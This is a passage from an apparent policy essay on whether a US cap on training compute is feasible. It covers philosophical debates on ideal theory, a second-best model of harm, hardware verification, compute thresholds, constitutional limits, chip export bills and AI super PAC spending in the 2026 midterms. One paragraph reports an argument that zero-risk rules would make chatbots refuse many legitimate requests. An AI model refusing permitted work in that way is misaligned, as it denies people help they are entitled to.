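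The stock has to cover all the requirements at once. In Wiens's illustration, a reform needs 12 units of institutional capacity, 20 of motivation, 5 of technology and $15 million. A society might be able to obtain each of these separately but not all of them together. A compute cap could easily have this problem. Its sponsor might be able to get the votes for the cap or the money for inspectors, but not both, if winning the votes requires promising a small budget.

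In the formal model, Wiens describes a possible world at a time *t* by four items:

w_t = ⟨r, v, c, s⟩

Here *r* stands for the stock of resources, *v* for the processes that convert one resource into another, *c* for the causal processes through which people use resources to bring about outcomes, and *s* for the social and political conditions of interest. An outcome is feasible only if it occurs in some world that could develop from the actual world's present *r*, *v*, *c* and *s*. Wiens offers this only as a necessary condition, so an outcome could meet it and still be infeasible.

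Wiens counts motivation among the resources, whereas Lawford-Smith doesn't treat an agent's own motivation as a constraint. But Wiens excludes only what people are incapable of being motivated to do, not everything they refuse to do. He adds that such limits need not reflect badly on anyone, since decent people may be unable to bring themselves to cooperate when the stakes are high and they have no assurance that others will do the same.

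Wiens then uses the frontier to argue against ideals as targets. If the ideal lies within the frontier, it is the best feasible outcome and reformers should aim at it. If it lies beyond the frontier, the best feasible outcome is something else, and pursuing the ideal leads to that outcome only if the two paths happen to converge. Reformers therefore need to know where the frontier is before they can decide whether to aim at the ideal. Wiens thinks nobody can estimate that with any confidence beyond the medium term, because too many variables interact and because philosophers' ideals are so unlike the present.

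### Starting from a failure

If ideals make poor targets, reformers need another starting point. In *Prescribing Institutions Without Ideal Theory*, Wiens recommends the method engineers use after a bridge collapses. They identify the failure, diagnose its cause, design something that avoids it, and then look for ways the new design might fail.

Wiens's main example of the opposite method is Allen Buchanan's proposal for recognising new states. Buchanan starts from principles of justice and concludes that international law should recognise a new state only if it respects basic human rights and is minimally democratic. Existing states would have to adopt the rule, and Wiens asks why they would. Some violate human rights themselves, and others depend on oil from governments that do. A worldwide compute cap derived from principles alone would face the same problem, because governments would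 still need a reason to sign.

The aide might begin a failure analysis with a developer that releases a model although its own tests found it dangerous. If nobody outside the company knew about the results, the remedy might be disclosure. If regulators knew but had no power to act, they would need authority to block the release. A compute cap may not be the right remedy in either case, because it limits the size of a training run and doesn't govern what a company does with a model under the limit. Someone who started from an ideal regime that included a cap could easily miss this.

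Wiens argues that we can recognise a failure without an ideal by comparing the present situation with feasible alternatives. To judge American health care, for example, one could compare it with health care in Canada, Sweden, Cuba and several other countries, rank them, and argue about the reasons for the ranking. That argument would appeal to values such as well-being and equal treatment, but it wouldn't require a description of the perfect health system. I find this convincing, because most people can see that it is bad for a company to conceal a serious accident, whatever they think the ideal regime would be.

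The method works less well for disasters that haven't happened yet. Wiens counts an arrangement as a failure if it imposes an undue risk of a bad outcome, so the aide doesn't have to wait for a catastrophe. But a diagnosis of a possible catastrophe is partly a forecast, and it will rest on much weaker evidence than a diagnosis of a bridge collapse.

### When one developer is out of reach

When an ideal is infeasible, trying to get as close to it as possible can be a mistake. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed why in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956). They proved that when an economy can't meet one of the conditions for the best outcome, meeting all the others is not, in general, the best it can do.

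The idea applies beyond economics. Estlund's *Utopophobia* (2014) gives the example of a surgeon who ought to make an incision and then sew it up. If the surgeon won't sew it up, making the incision is worse than doing nothing, even though it is half of the right procedure.

A similar problem arises for a compute cap. Suppose three developers, A, B and C, would each cause an expected harm of 10 through their large training runs. Let *s* be the share of large-scale training that the cap eliminates at each developer it covers. The first cuts remove the most dangerous runs, so the expected harm from a covered developer falls to 10(1 − s)². If the cap covers all three, the total is 30(1 − s)², and the best choice is s = 1, which eliminates the harm.

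Now suppose that C operates in a country the law can't reach. As A and B cut back, some of their customers and researchers move to C, and the harm from C rises to 10(1 + ks), where *k* measures how strong this shift is. Total harm is then

H(s) = 20(1 − s)² + 10(1 + ks)

If k = 1, the results are as follows.

| Share of large-scale training eliminated at A and B | Harm from A and B | Harm from C | Total harm |
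|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Half | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Three quarters | 1.25 | 17.5 | 18.75 |
| All | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The best rule eliminates three quarters of the training at A and B. Eliminating all of it resembles the ideal more closely but does no better than eliminating half. Setting the derivative of H(s) to zero gives the general answer for *k* between 0 and 4, which is s = 1 − k/4. If nothing moves to C, eliminating all training at A and B is still best. If *k* is 4 or more, it is best to have no cap.

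This shows only that binding everyone within reach isn't necessarily the next best option when binding everyone would be best. It doesn't support weak caps in general. The best cap depends on *k*, which would be negative if Lifland and colleagues are right that an American slowdown would slow Chinese companies too. The strictest cap on American developers would then be best in this model, and it would do more good than its direct effect suggests.

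Someone who favors using ideals could fix the comparison by measuring closeness to the ideal in total harm instead of the number of developers the law binds, since the original rule was ideal because of its low total harm. But an aide who can estimate the total harm under each cap can rank the caps by those estimates alone, without referring to the ideal.

### Comparing real options with real options

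The economist Harold Demsetz made a related complaint in 1969. He thought other economists, particularly Kenneth Arrow, were comparing actual markets with an ideal, finding the markets inefficient, and concluding that the government should step in. Demsetz called this the nirvana approach, and people now usually call it the nirvana fallacy. The proper comparison is between arrangements that could exist, with the faults they would have.

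In *Nirvana AI Governance*, Zhang (2025) argues that some proposals for AI regulation make three errors that Demsetz described. The "grass is always greener" fallacy is to show that one institution performs badly and infer that another would do better. According to Zhang, advocates of licensing commit it if they point to companies' profit motive without showing that a government agency has the expertise and speed to do better. The "free lunch" fallacy is to ignore a remedy's drawbacks. Zhang's example is a provision in China's rules on generative AI that he reads as setting a zero-risk standard, which would lead chatbots to refuse many legitimate requests. The third error is to assume that "the people could be different". Zhang finds it in writers who want AI systems to explain their decisions more fully than anyone expects of humans, whose own reasoning is often obscure.

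This is a useful check on a compute cap. The aide should compare the present situation with the cap as a particular agency would run it, including its likely budget and mistakes. But Zhang's comparison is uneven, because he compares an idealised market with a flawed government. He writes that under enough market pressure companies will improve their systems and make them safer "automatically, voluntarily, and continuously". He also says that self-regulation works especially well when users can see the improvement. Users may never notice that a model has helped a stranger plan an attack, though they would probably notice a chatbot that gives wrong answers.

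Zhang also recommends comparing the risks of AI with those that society already lives with. This comparison is sensible for bias or misinformation, which existed long before AI, but it gives much less guidance about a catastrophe that has no everyday counterpart.

### Whose unwillingness counts

So far the dispute has been about how useful ideals are to reformers. Estlund mainly asks whether a standard can be correct even if nobody will ever meet it, and he thinks it can. When critics complain that people will never do what a theory of justice requires, he answers, "I never said they would." People may be able to meet a standard that they never will meet, like the father who could get to the hockey game but almost certainly won't, and Estlund accepts only inability as a reason to withdraw a requirement. If developers ought to stop training dangerous systems, their unwillingness to stop is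 a fault in them, and the requirement still applies.

Estlund uses the term "complacent realism" for the view that people and institutions should be exactly as they are. He doesn't think anyone holds it, since any criticism of an actual law departs from it. A drafter could still end up close to it by dropping every demand that some company is unwilling to meet.

David Estlund accepts that people also need what he calls concessive theory, which covers what to do given that someone won't act as they should. He borrows the case of Professor Procrastinate from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. The professor ought to agree to review a paper and then do it on time. Because he knows he would put it off, he should decline, but this doesn't excuse his procrastination. Likewise, Congress might have a duty to pass a cap and fund its inspectors. If it will never fund them, passing the cap could be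 a mistake, because honest companies would obey it and others would not. Congress would still be failing in its duty to do both.

Enoch (2018), in *Against Utopianism*, agrees with nearly all of this but thinks it misses the most serious worry about feasibility. Politics involves many agents, and one agent's likely failure can change what another ought to do. Suppose the professor has an assistant who decides which reviews to accept. The professor's habits don't excuse the professor, but they give the assistant an excellent reason to decline. Similarly, in Enoch's example of a child drowning near a lifeguard, a bystander may be entitled to leave the rescue to the lifeguard, but has to jump in after learning that the lifeguard won't.

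Enoch reports that Estlund doesn't regard this as inconsistent with his view. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about which question matters more in politics, and Enoch's question usually matters more to someone drafting a bill. If developers won't comply, Congress has a reason to pay for inspectors, even though this doesn't excuse the developers.

Enoch's argument therefore supports the aide's existing rule of taking everyone else's likely conduct as given, but not the sponsor's own reluctance. "Likely conduct" has to include how others would respond to what the sponsor does. For China, the estimate needed is what it would do after the United States adopted a cap, which may differ from its present policy.

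### How AI researchers have used the distinction

The debate reached AI through research on biased algorithms, before frontier regulation was a prominent issue. In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020), Sina Fazelpour and Zachary Lipton criticised a common method. Researchers would choose a statistic that should be equal between groups in a fair world, measure the gap in the actual world, and adjust an algorithm to close it. Fazelpour and Lipton objected that this ignores how the gap arose, who is responsible for it and what the adjustment would do. For example, a bank that equalised its approval rates between groups might leave some borrowers with loans they couldn't repay. This is another example of the problem of second best, although these systems made decisions about individuals and were much simpler than today's frontier models.

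Other researchers have defended ideals. Allan Dafoe's 2018 research agenda for AI governance included ideal governance, the study of what institutions and norms for advanced AI should eventually look like. In *Possible directions in AI ideal governance research*, Gillis proposes questions for this field. Some are about what the best result of enacting a given policy would be, and others are about which strategies would lead to a given ideal scenario.

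Gillis acknowledges the objection that such theories don't always help to guide action, and lists as an open question how they can be useful when the distant future is so hard to predict. Gaus and Wiens would say that this is the central difficulty, and the list doesn't resolve it. Gillis also helpfully suggests that authors decide whether their ideal is meant to motivate people or to guide their actions. The objections from uncertainty and second best apply mainly to ideals as guides. An ideal could still give people a reason to care about AI policy, or suggest an option nobody had considered, such as an international inspectorate. The aide would then have to assess that option like any other.

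### One compute cap under each position

Suppose Congress is considering a cap on the compute used in any single training run in the United States, enforced by federal inspectors who have no power over developers abroad. Sen's method is the most practical way to choose between this cap and its alternatives, provided that the aide uses Enoch's assumptions about other people's conduct and checks, as Wiens recommends, that the votes, staff and money are available together. Simmons's concern is still a good reason to look for clauses that would make a better law harder to pass later. The positions differ over the cap as follows.

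| Position | Taken as given | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons | The long-term aim, such as a worldwide limit with outside inspection | Whether this cap is a step towards it |
| Sen | The options available now, including no new law | What the best possible regime would be |
| Gaus | Present institutions, and how little anyone knows about very different ones | Whether to give up a surer gain for a chance at the worldwide limit |
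| Wiens | Present resources, the ways of converting them, and the failure that needs a remedy | Whether a cap is the right remedy |
| Estlund | What developers and legislators are able to do | Whether they will do it, which doesn't affect their duty |
| Enoch | The likely conduct of everyone except the agent who is deciding | What that agent should do in response |
| Lipsey and Lancaster | That the law can't bind developers abroad | How strictly to bind developers at home |
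| Demsetz | The actual faults and costs of both regulators and markets | Which of them would handle the risk better |

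## Testing the technical and legal constraints on governing compute

The aide should look for hard constraints first, because a single one would rule out the cap however many members supported it. Steven Koonin, a former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, accepts in *Regulating AI Development* (2026) that governments can regulate how people use AI, for example in hiring or medicine. But he argues that three features of the development of more capable systems "define hard constraints on what any governance regime can achieve": outsiders can't verify what developers are doing, states follow their own interests, and AI's benefits give too many people a reason to resist restraint.

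### Two of Koonin's constraints are soft

Koonin argues that states keep agreements that are easy to comply with and abandon burdensome ones, as they did with successive climate agreements. He expects agreements on AI to fare worse because AI also brings military power. National self-interest would be a hard constraint only if no available action could give an agreement any chance of holding. But Koonin writes that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons did slow it, and succeeded where the United States and its allies kept up pressure on particular states. This suggests that self-interest is a soft constraint, even if the incentives to break an agreement are strong, because pressure can sometimes overcome it.

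In the argument from benefits, Koonin expects doctors, farmers, software developers and eventually most patients to oppose limits on AI, so that no administration could maintain them for long. He calls sustained restraint "probably unsustainable", a judgement of probability that belongs under the scalar test. The probability also depends on which limit is imposed. A cap on the largest training runs would delay some future benefits but leave hospitals free to use the models they already have.

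Koonin may mean only that clever drafting can't remove these obstacles, which is a weaker and more plausible claim. His recommendations fit that reading. He supports narrow agreements on uses such as designing biological weapons, and he thinks some authoritarian governments might accept such agreements. He also wants public money for research that could loosen the constraints over time.

### What an inspector could find

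Verification is the best candidate for a hard constraint because it depends partly on physics, not only on what people are willing to do. Koonin says AI offers nothing like the checks available for nuclear and biological weapons. Nuclear weapons require enrichment plants, reactors and rare materials, which inspectors can visit and count. Biological weapons are harder to detect, but companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences. With AI, he says, a data centre that trains models looks much like one that serves advertising, the methods are public, anyone can copy a finished model in seconds, and the laboratory could be "a bedroom (or a bunker)".

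Much of this is true of finished models but not of the largest training runs. A cap applies before there is a model to copy, when the developer needs a great many chips in buildings with a large power supply. Advocates of compute governance reply to Koonin that inspectors can check these clusters, their electricity use and the small number of chipmakers.

The two sides are mostly right about projects of different sizes. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day for training BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, or an average of 150 kilowatts. A 100-megawatt data centre, like those Sastry and colleagues counted, can draw more than 600 times as much. Infrared images can reveal its heat, and its suppliers and electricity company will know about it.

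For the largest projects, then, the advocates are right that there is plenty to detect. Working out what a site is doing is harder. Electricity use alone doesn't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often such monitoring would raise false alarms. Cloud companies have better information. Using data on power, network traffic and chip activity, researchers have trained classifiers that identify AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative settings. A company renting out machines could often tell whether a customer was training a 70-billion-parameter model or running a weather forecast. Koonin says the two are indistinguishable, which may be true for someone outside the building. However, nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against customers trying to mislead them.

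Koonin is right about small projects. No realistic inspection regime would find everyone who adapts an open model on a few machines.

Projects that use a few thousand chips at each of several sites are difficult to detect. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect advances in distributed training to let many data centres work as one, so they recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on finding secret buildings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that whistleblower programmes and chain-of-custody records could still work if developers split their training among small clusters. Whether verification is a hard constraint on a compute cap therefore depends on how much computation a dangerous system needs. Inspectors have a good chance of finding a project that needs 100,000 chips, but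 almost no chance of finding one that needs ten.

### Which controls exist and which need research

Ansari sorts 20 hardware-related mechanisms into four classes of readiness. Some fall into more than one class because a simple version exists but a secure one does not.

| Class | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Products or working prototypes exist | Cloud billing records, site inspections, export controls |
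| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Identity checks on cloud customers, a chip registry, location checks by software |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Chips that meter their own computation, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, hardware off-switches |
| Speculative | No clear route to building it | Training runs that start only after several governments approve them cryptographically |

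A domestic regulator can do most of its work with mechanisms from the first two classes. The aide's cap could rely on cloud records, reports and inspections, so it doesn't need a new kind of chip. A treaty between rivals would benefit most from mechanisms from the third class. Ansari calls this mismatch the paper's central finding. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and chip companies or intelligence agencies may be further ahead than they have disclosed.

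How secure a mechanism has to be depends on who might attack it. Ansari distinguishes commercial companies, well-resourced non-state groups, and states. A control is secure enough against companies and non-state groups if defeating it costs more than complying. A state with specialised laboratories could probably defeat the protection on a single chip, but doing so for thousands of chips would be extremely expensive. Against states, Ansari recommends making chips tamper-evident, so that interference leaves traces for inspectors to find. Similarly, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can't make cheating impossible, but it can make cheating likely to be discovered. Verification may therefore be feasible even if someone could tamper with a chip.

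Time may be the tighter limit. Governments can insist on new features in AI chips only while a few companies in a few countries make them. Ansari expects that leverage to weaken by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and about 2036 on optimistic ones. He cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If work started in January 2027, it would finish between the middle of 2032 and the start of 2035, after the pessimistic date but at least a year before the optimistic one. Both dates are rough scenarios, so the comparison is a reason to start soon, not a forecast that the controls will come too late.

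Scher and Thiergart describe a possible shortcut, a secure processor that engineers could add to existing chips. In 2024 they thought the processor would probably take less than two years to design and test. In April 2026 Ansari reported that nobody had yet fabricated the design or tested it against physical attack.

Governments can also make up for missing technology by granting more access. International inspectors could count chips and install cameras immediately, if governments let them in. To check that a site isn't breaking a training limit, Scher and Thiergart propose accounting for how its chips are used. Suppose a site runs 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 216 million chip-hours, and a forbidden run would take 70 million. If inspectors can confirm how the site used 80 per cent of its hours, the remaining 43 million are too few for a forbidden run, but if they can confirm only 60 per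 cent, the remaining 86 million are enough. Inspectors would have to add up the unconfirmed hours across the whole country, because a forbidden run could be split between sites.

Confirming those hours is the hard part. One method is to rerun a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, but no such centre exists yet. Scher and Thiergart conclude that verification of many agreements is probably feasible even at short notice, but they assume substantial political will from the start. Their conclusion is about what governments could do if they tried, and it includes no estimate of how likely they are to try.

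Institutions also take time to set up. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio note in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (2024) that seven years passed between the first American plans for international control of nuclear material and the speech that started serious talks on the IAEA. Negotiating the agency's statute took three more years, and bringing it into force took another year. If a similar process started in 2027 and also took eleven years, it would end in 2038, later than even Ansari's optimistic date.

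### How a compute threshold loses its grip

A compute cap or reporting duty needs a numerical threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risk, and President Biden's order set a reporting threshold of 10^26. Such thresholds work only as long as training compute remains a reasonable guide to what a model can do.

Better algorithms weaken that link. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a capability takes an amount *C* today and the requirement falls by a factor *r* each year, then after *t* years it takes C/r^t. For a capability that takes 10^26 operations today, the two ends of the range give these results:

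| Years from now | Falling 3-fold a year | Falling 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^20 |

A threshold of 10^25 would stop covering that capability after about two years at the slow rate and about seven months at the fast one. With a range this wide, legislators cannot write a reliable schedule of threshold reductions into a statute.

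Running a model for longer also weakens the link between training compute and capability. A model can reason at greater length, or make many attempts at a problem and keep the best. Suppose it solves a problem on 5 per cent of its attempts, the attempts are independent, and a program can recognise a correct answer. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − 0.95^k, which is about 92 per cent for 50 attempts, with no extra training. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives an example in which a capability that would otherwise need 10^26 operations of training might need only 10^24 if the model uses more compute each time someone runs it. None of the regimes it surveys attaches a duty to this use of compute after training.

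Having a model attempt every question fifty times takes about fifty times as many operations as having it answer once, so anyone offering such a service to millions of people would still need a large data centre. Cloud records and chip counts could reveal the data centre even though a cap on training compute wouldn't apply. A small group using the same model on a few problems would be much harder to notice.

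It isn't obvious whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the European threshold to 10^26. Frontier training compute has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers a growing number of models that are no longer at the frontier. A threshold meant to identify frontier models should therefore rise, while one meant to mark a fixed level of danger should fall. Drafters who want to do both need two thresholds, or a second test based on what a model can do.

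A legislature can partly address this by letting an agency revise the threshold, so the weakening of thresholds is a soft constraint for now, though it could become a hard one. *The Closing Window* describes the extreme case, in which one consumer graphics chip can train a catastrophically dangerous model and regulating through compute probably becomes infeasible. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes that chips were never a permanent chokepoint. That seems right to me, but a control that works for eight years may still be worth having.

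### What Congress can change in the law

A cap that inspectors could enforce might still fail in court. The legal obstacles differ in who can remove them.

Agencies can do only what statutes allow. Biden's order based its reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on supplying national defence. An agency that tried to base a compute cap on such an old law would have to contend with *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress for rules of great economic and political significance. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), judges also no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary testing of frontier models and, as Koonin notes, expressly ruled out any reading of it that would authorise mandatory licensing.

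These are serious obstacles for a regulator acting alone, but not for Congress. The regulator's lack of authority is a reason for Congress to pass a statute that names the cap, the agency and the penalties. A later president couldn't repeal that statute by order.

Congress can't change constitutional limits by passing an ordinary law, but it can draft bills with them in mind. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that government safety inspectors generally need a warrant to enter a workplace without the owner's consent, but that they don't need evidence of a crime to get one. A bill that includes a warrant procedure would therefore be legally safer than one that lets inspectors enter without a warrant. Confidential information needs similar care, because the Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property and that the government may owe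 compensation for disclosing them. Bernabei and colleagues recommend that monitors on chips collect very little, such as whether a training run has passed the threshold, and no training data.

The free speech question is less settled. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code, and a developer could argue that limiting training limits expression. The government would answer that a cap restricts the amount of computation, regardless of what the resulting model outputs. I think that answer is fairly strong for a cap on operations and weaker for a rule that depends on a model's outputs.

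It is also unclear how far the government can make a company build a monitoring tool. In 2016 the FBI tried to use a general statute from 1789 to make Apple help it open a suspect's iPhone. Bernabei and colleagues recount that the bureau paid someone else to break into the phone before the court heard the dispute, so the question went unanswered. A modern law that required specific features in AI chips would give the government a better case, although companies could raise Apple's constitutional objections again.

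Jurisdiction is the limit Congress can do least about. Courts presume that American statutes apply only within the United States. Congress can override that presumption by saying so clearly, but it can't give American inspectors a right to enter a data centre in China. Koonin adds that a developer that disliked American supervision could move abroad, whereas a bank can't easily escape its supervisors because it needs a charter and access to the central bank. But a frontier developer that moved would still need advanced chips, and Washington controls many exports of those chips, which gives the United States some of the leverage it has over banks.

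### Chip tracking and export controls in December 2026

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though its policy has changed direction at times. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by early December 2026 the US was allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 case by case while withholding the newer Blackwell generation. Smuggling weakens the controls. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, but the total is uncertain because it depends on how much smuggling has gone undetected.

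Tavenner's article is an interview about a study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. The study compared five ways to check where a chip is, and found that only physical inspection and ping-based checks were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply after ten milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be slow. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks did. The researchers still regard inspections as a useful supplement, because ping-based checks have serious limitations.

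Congress is now close to requiring checks of this kind. On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, and the House could vote on it within days, as Shepardson and Freifeld reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026). The text includes three measures on chips:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban exports of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress a say over other advanced sales.
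- The Chip Security Act would require companies to track chips that they send abroad.
- The MATCH Act would push allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Negotiators softened it before it went into the bill.

The bill would also require licences for remote access to AI chips. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Congress was on track to pass the measures, but a similar measure was dropped from last year's defence bill.

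These measures would give the government better records of where chips go, which a cap or a treaty could later use, but they would not cap training in the United States. Enforcement also needs staff, which Congress can pay for. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* notes that Congress recently raised the budget of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau by 23 per cent. In May the Senate unanimously passed a separate bill to reward people who report smuggling, according to Rocco's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Stop Stealing our Chips Act*.

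### "Not built yet" and "cannot be built"

The dispute over chip tracking shows how this test can go wrong. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a House Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment, so the account rests on Foster's word. But there is other evidence that tracking is feasible. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports a demonstration of delay-based location checks on Nvidia's H100 chips.

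The technology was "new" and "untested" in March 2026, but that does not show it is "infeasible." Showing that would take evidence about what engineers could achieve if they tried, such as a physical limit or a series of failed attempts. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises a separate concern, that tracking features could make chips less secure. That might be a good reason to reject or redesign the features, but it assumes that companies can build them.

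Legislators can also make the opposite mistake and treat a plausible design as a finished product. If the aide's bill required every AI chip to meter its own computation from next year, manufacturers couldn't comply, and the regulator would have to either ignore the law or stop sales. Ansari advises governments to fund research on such designs before making them compulsory.

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March avoids this error but risks the first one. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its text, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require tracking by "techniques that are feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment". That wording wouldn't require anyone to do the impossible. But if a much better method became available two years later, a manufacturer could argue that the law didn't require it. Tying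 the duty to what is feasible when the department writes or revises its rules would avoid both problems.

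## Testing lobbying and the points where a bill can be blocked

Nothing in chip technology or constitutional law rules out the aide's cap, so its chances depend mostly on the people who could vote it down or block a vote. Their opposition is a soft constraint, since opponents can lose, change their minds or run out of money. But it may still leave the bill with a 1 per cent chance of passing, so the aide needs to know how strong the opposition is and how long it will last.

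The aide should first find out who opposes the bill, what money and access to officials they have, and where in the process they can use them. A donor who frightens House members before a primary may have no influence over a president who can't run again. The aide should then ask whether the opponents object to any rule or only to this one. A company that objects to one clause might accept the bill without it, but if it would fight every rule, the bill's supporters have to win the vote despite its opposition.

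### Who is paying, and for what

The best-known opponent is Leading the Future, a super PAC. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the group launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from donors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and describes its aim as discouraging AI regulation. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) says the group wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws.

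Other AI money goes to groups that support regulation. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Its nonprofit arm said in June that it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Two newer groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, campaign against candidates they consider too friendly to the industry. The pro-safety side isn't fully open about its donors either, as Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* argues.

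Some of the industry's opposition has turned out to be negotiable. The advocacy group Encode describes the Trump administration and the leading AI companies as largely united in late 2025 in wanting as few rules as possible. By the following summer, the White House was taking more interest in regulating frontier models, and OpenAI had begun to distance itself from Leading the Future. Public First's leader credits pressure from his own network, though he has an interest in saying so. Leading the Future spent $200,000 supporting a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

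A compute cap might reunite the companies in opposition. Anthropic can support testing requirements that it expects to meet, but a strict cap would limit its training as much as OpenAI's, and Amodei has already called a pause undesirable. The aide therefore shouldn't count on Public First's millions to support the cap without asking first.

### What the money did in the midterms

The November 2026 general election was a test of both sides' spending. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million by 6 November, based on the campaign finance tracker run by the news outlet Transformer. The pro-safety side spent $44.4 million and Leading the Future's side spent $27.9 million. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) gave a total of $79 million three days earlier. Both totals come from filings with the Federal Election Commission,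 so the difference probably reflects which committees each tracker includes. Reports due on 3 December could change the totals, though probably not which side spent more.

Announced fundraising was a poor guide to election spending. Leading the Future and its affiliates said in April that they had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). By mid-October they had spent $28.4 million on the elections and had a little over $20 million left. That leaves about $90 million unexplained. Some may have been pledges that donors never paid, and some may have gone to other activities. A bill's drafter who assumed the full announced sum was available to defeat candidates would have greatly overestimated the threat.

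| Network | What it wants | Results in November, from Gage |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light federal rules that override state laws | Lost the South Carolina Senate race and House races in Montana and North Carolina; won in safe seats and in Florida's 25th District |
| Public First | Stronger safeguards | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Defeat of candidates friendly to the industry | All six targets lost |
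| Guardrails Alliance | Defeat of candidates friendly to the industry | All five targets lost |

These records need some qualification. Gage counts three competitive losses for Leading the Future, while Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counts only South Carolina. They disagree partly about North Carolina, where White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, reports that the network's $509,000 went to Laurie Buckhout's primary, which she won. The eleven defeats in the last two rows involve ten people, because both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Estimates of Leading the Future's spending on the South Carolina race range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million.

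Much of the money went into primaries. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two largest networks spent $50.7 million on them, including $21.3 million on one Democratic contest in Manhattan. There, Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's law on frontier AI, and Public First supported him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Fortune (2026) reported that Lasher told the companies in his victory speech that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them. He later endorsed aggressive federal regulation, so Leading the Future gained little on policy by defeating Bores.

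### Separating the money from the wave

Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, so many candidates would have won or lost without any AI money. Public First's record is a rough test of this, because it backed candidates from both parties for the same reason. If its support had been decisive, its Republicans should have done about as well as its Democrats. But party predicts the results much better than AI backing does. The four Democrats whom Gage lists won, and four of the five Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th District, a Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat the Republican backed by Public First.

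There were also very few races. If each of Leading the Future's three losing Republicans had a 30 per cent chance of winning in such a year, whatever the group spent, the chance that all three would lose is 0.7³, or about 34 per cent. Three losses would therefore be unsurprising if the money had no effect, and they are also compatible with a modest effect in either direction.

Win rates also mislead because super PACs often back candidates who are going to win anyway. An article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office counted 25 primary winners among the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed. Some won outright in Texas, where a candidate without a majority faces a run-off, and Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* points out that those races were never close. The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, boasted a success rate of about 92 per cent in 2026. White (2026),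 in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

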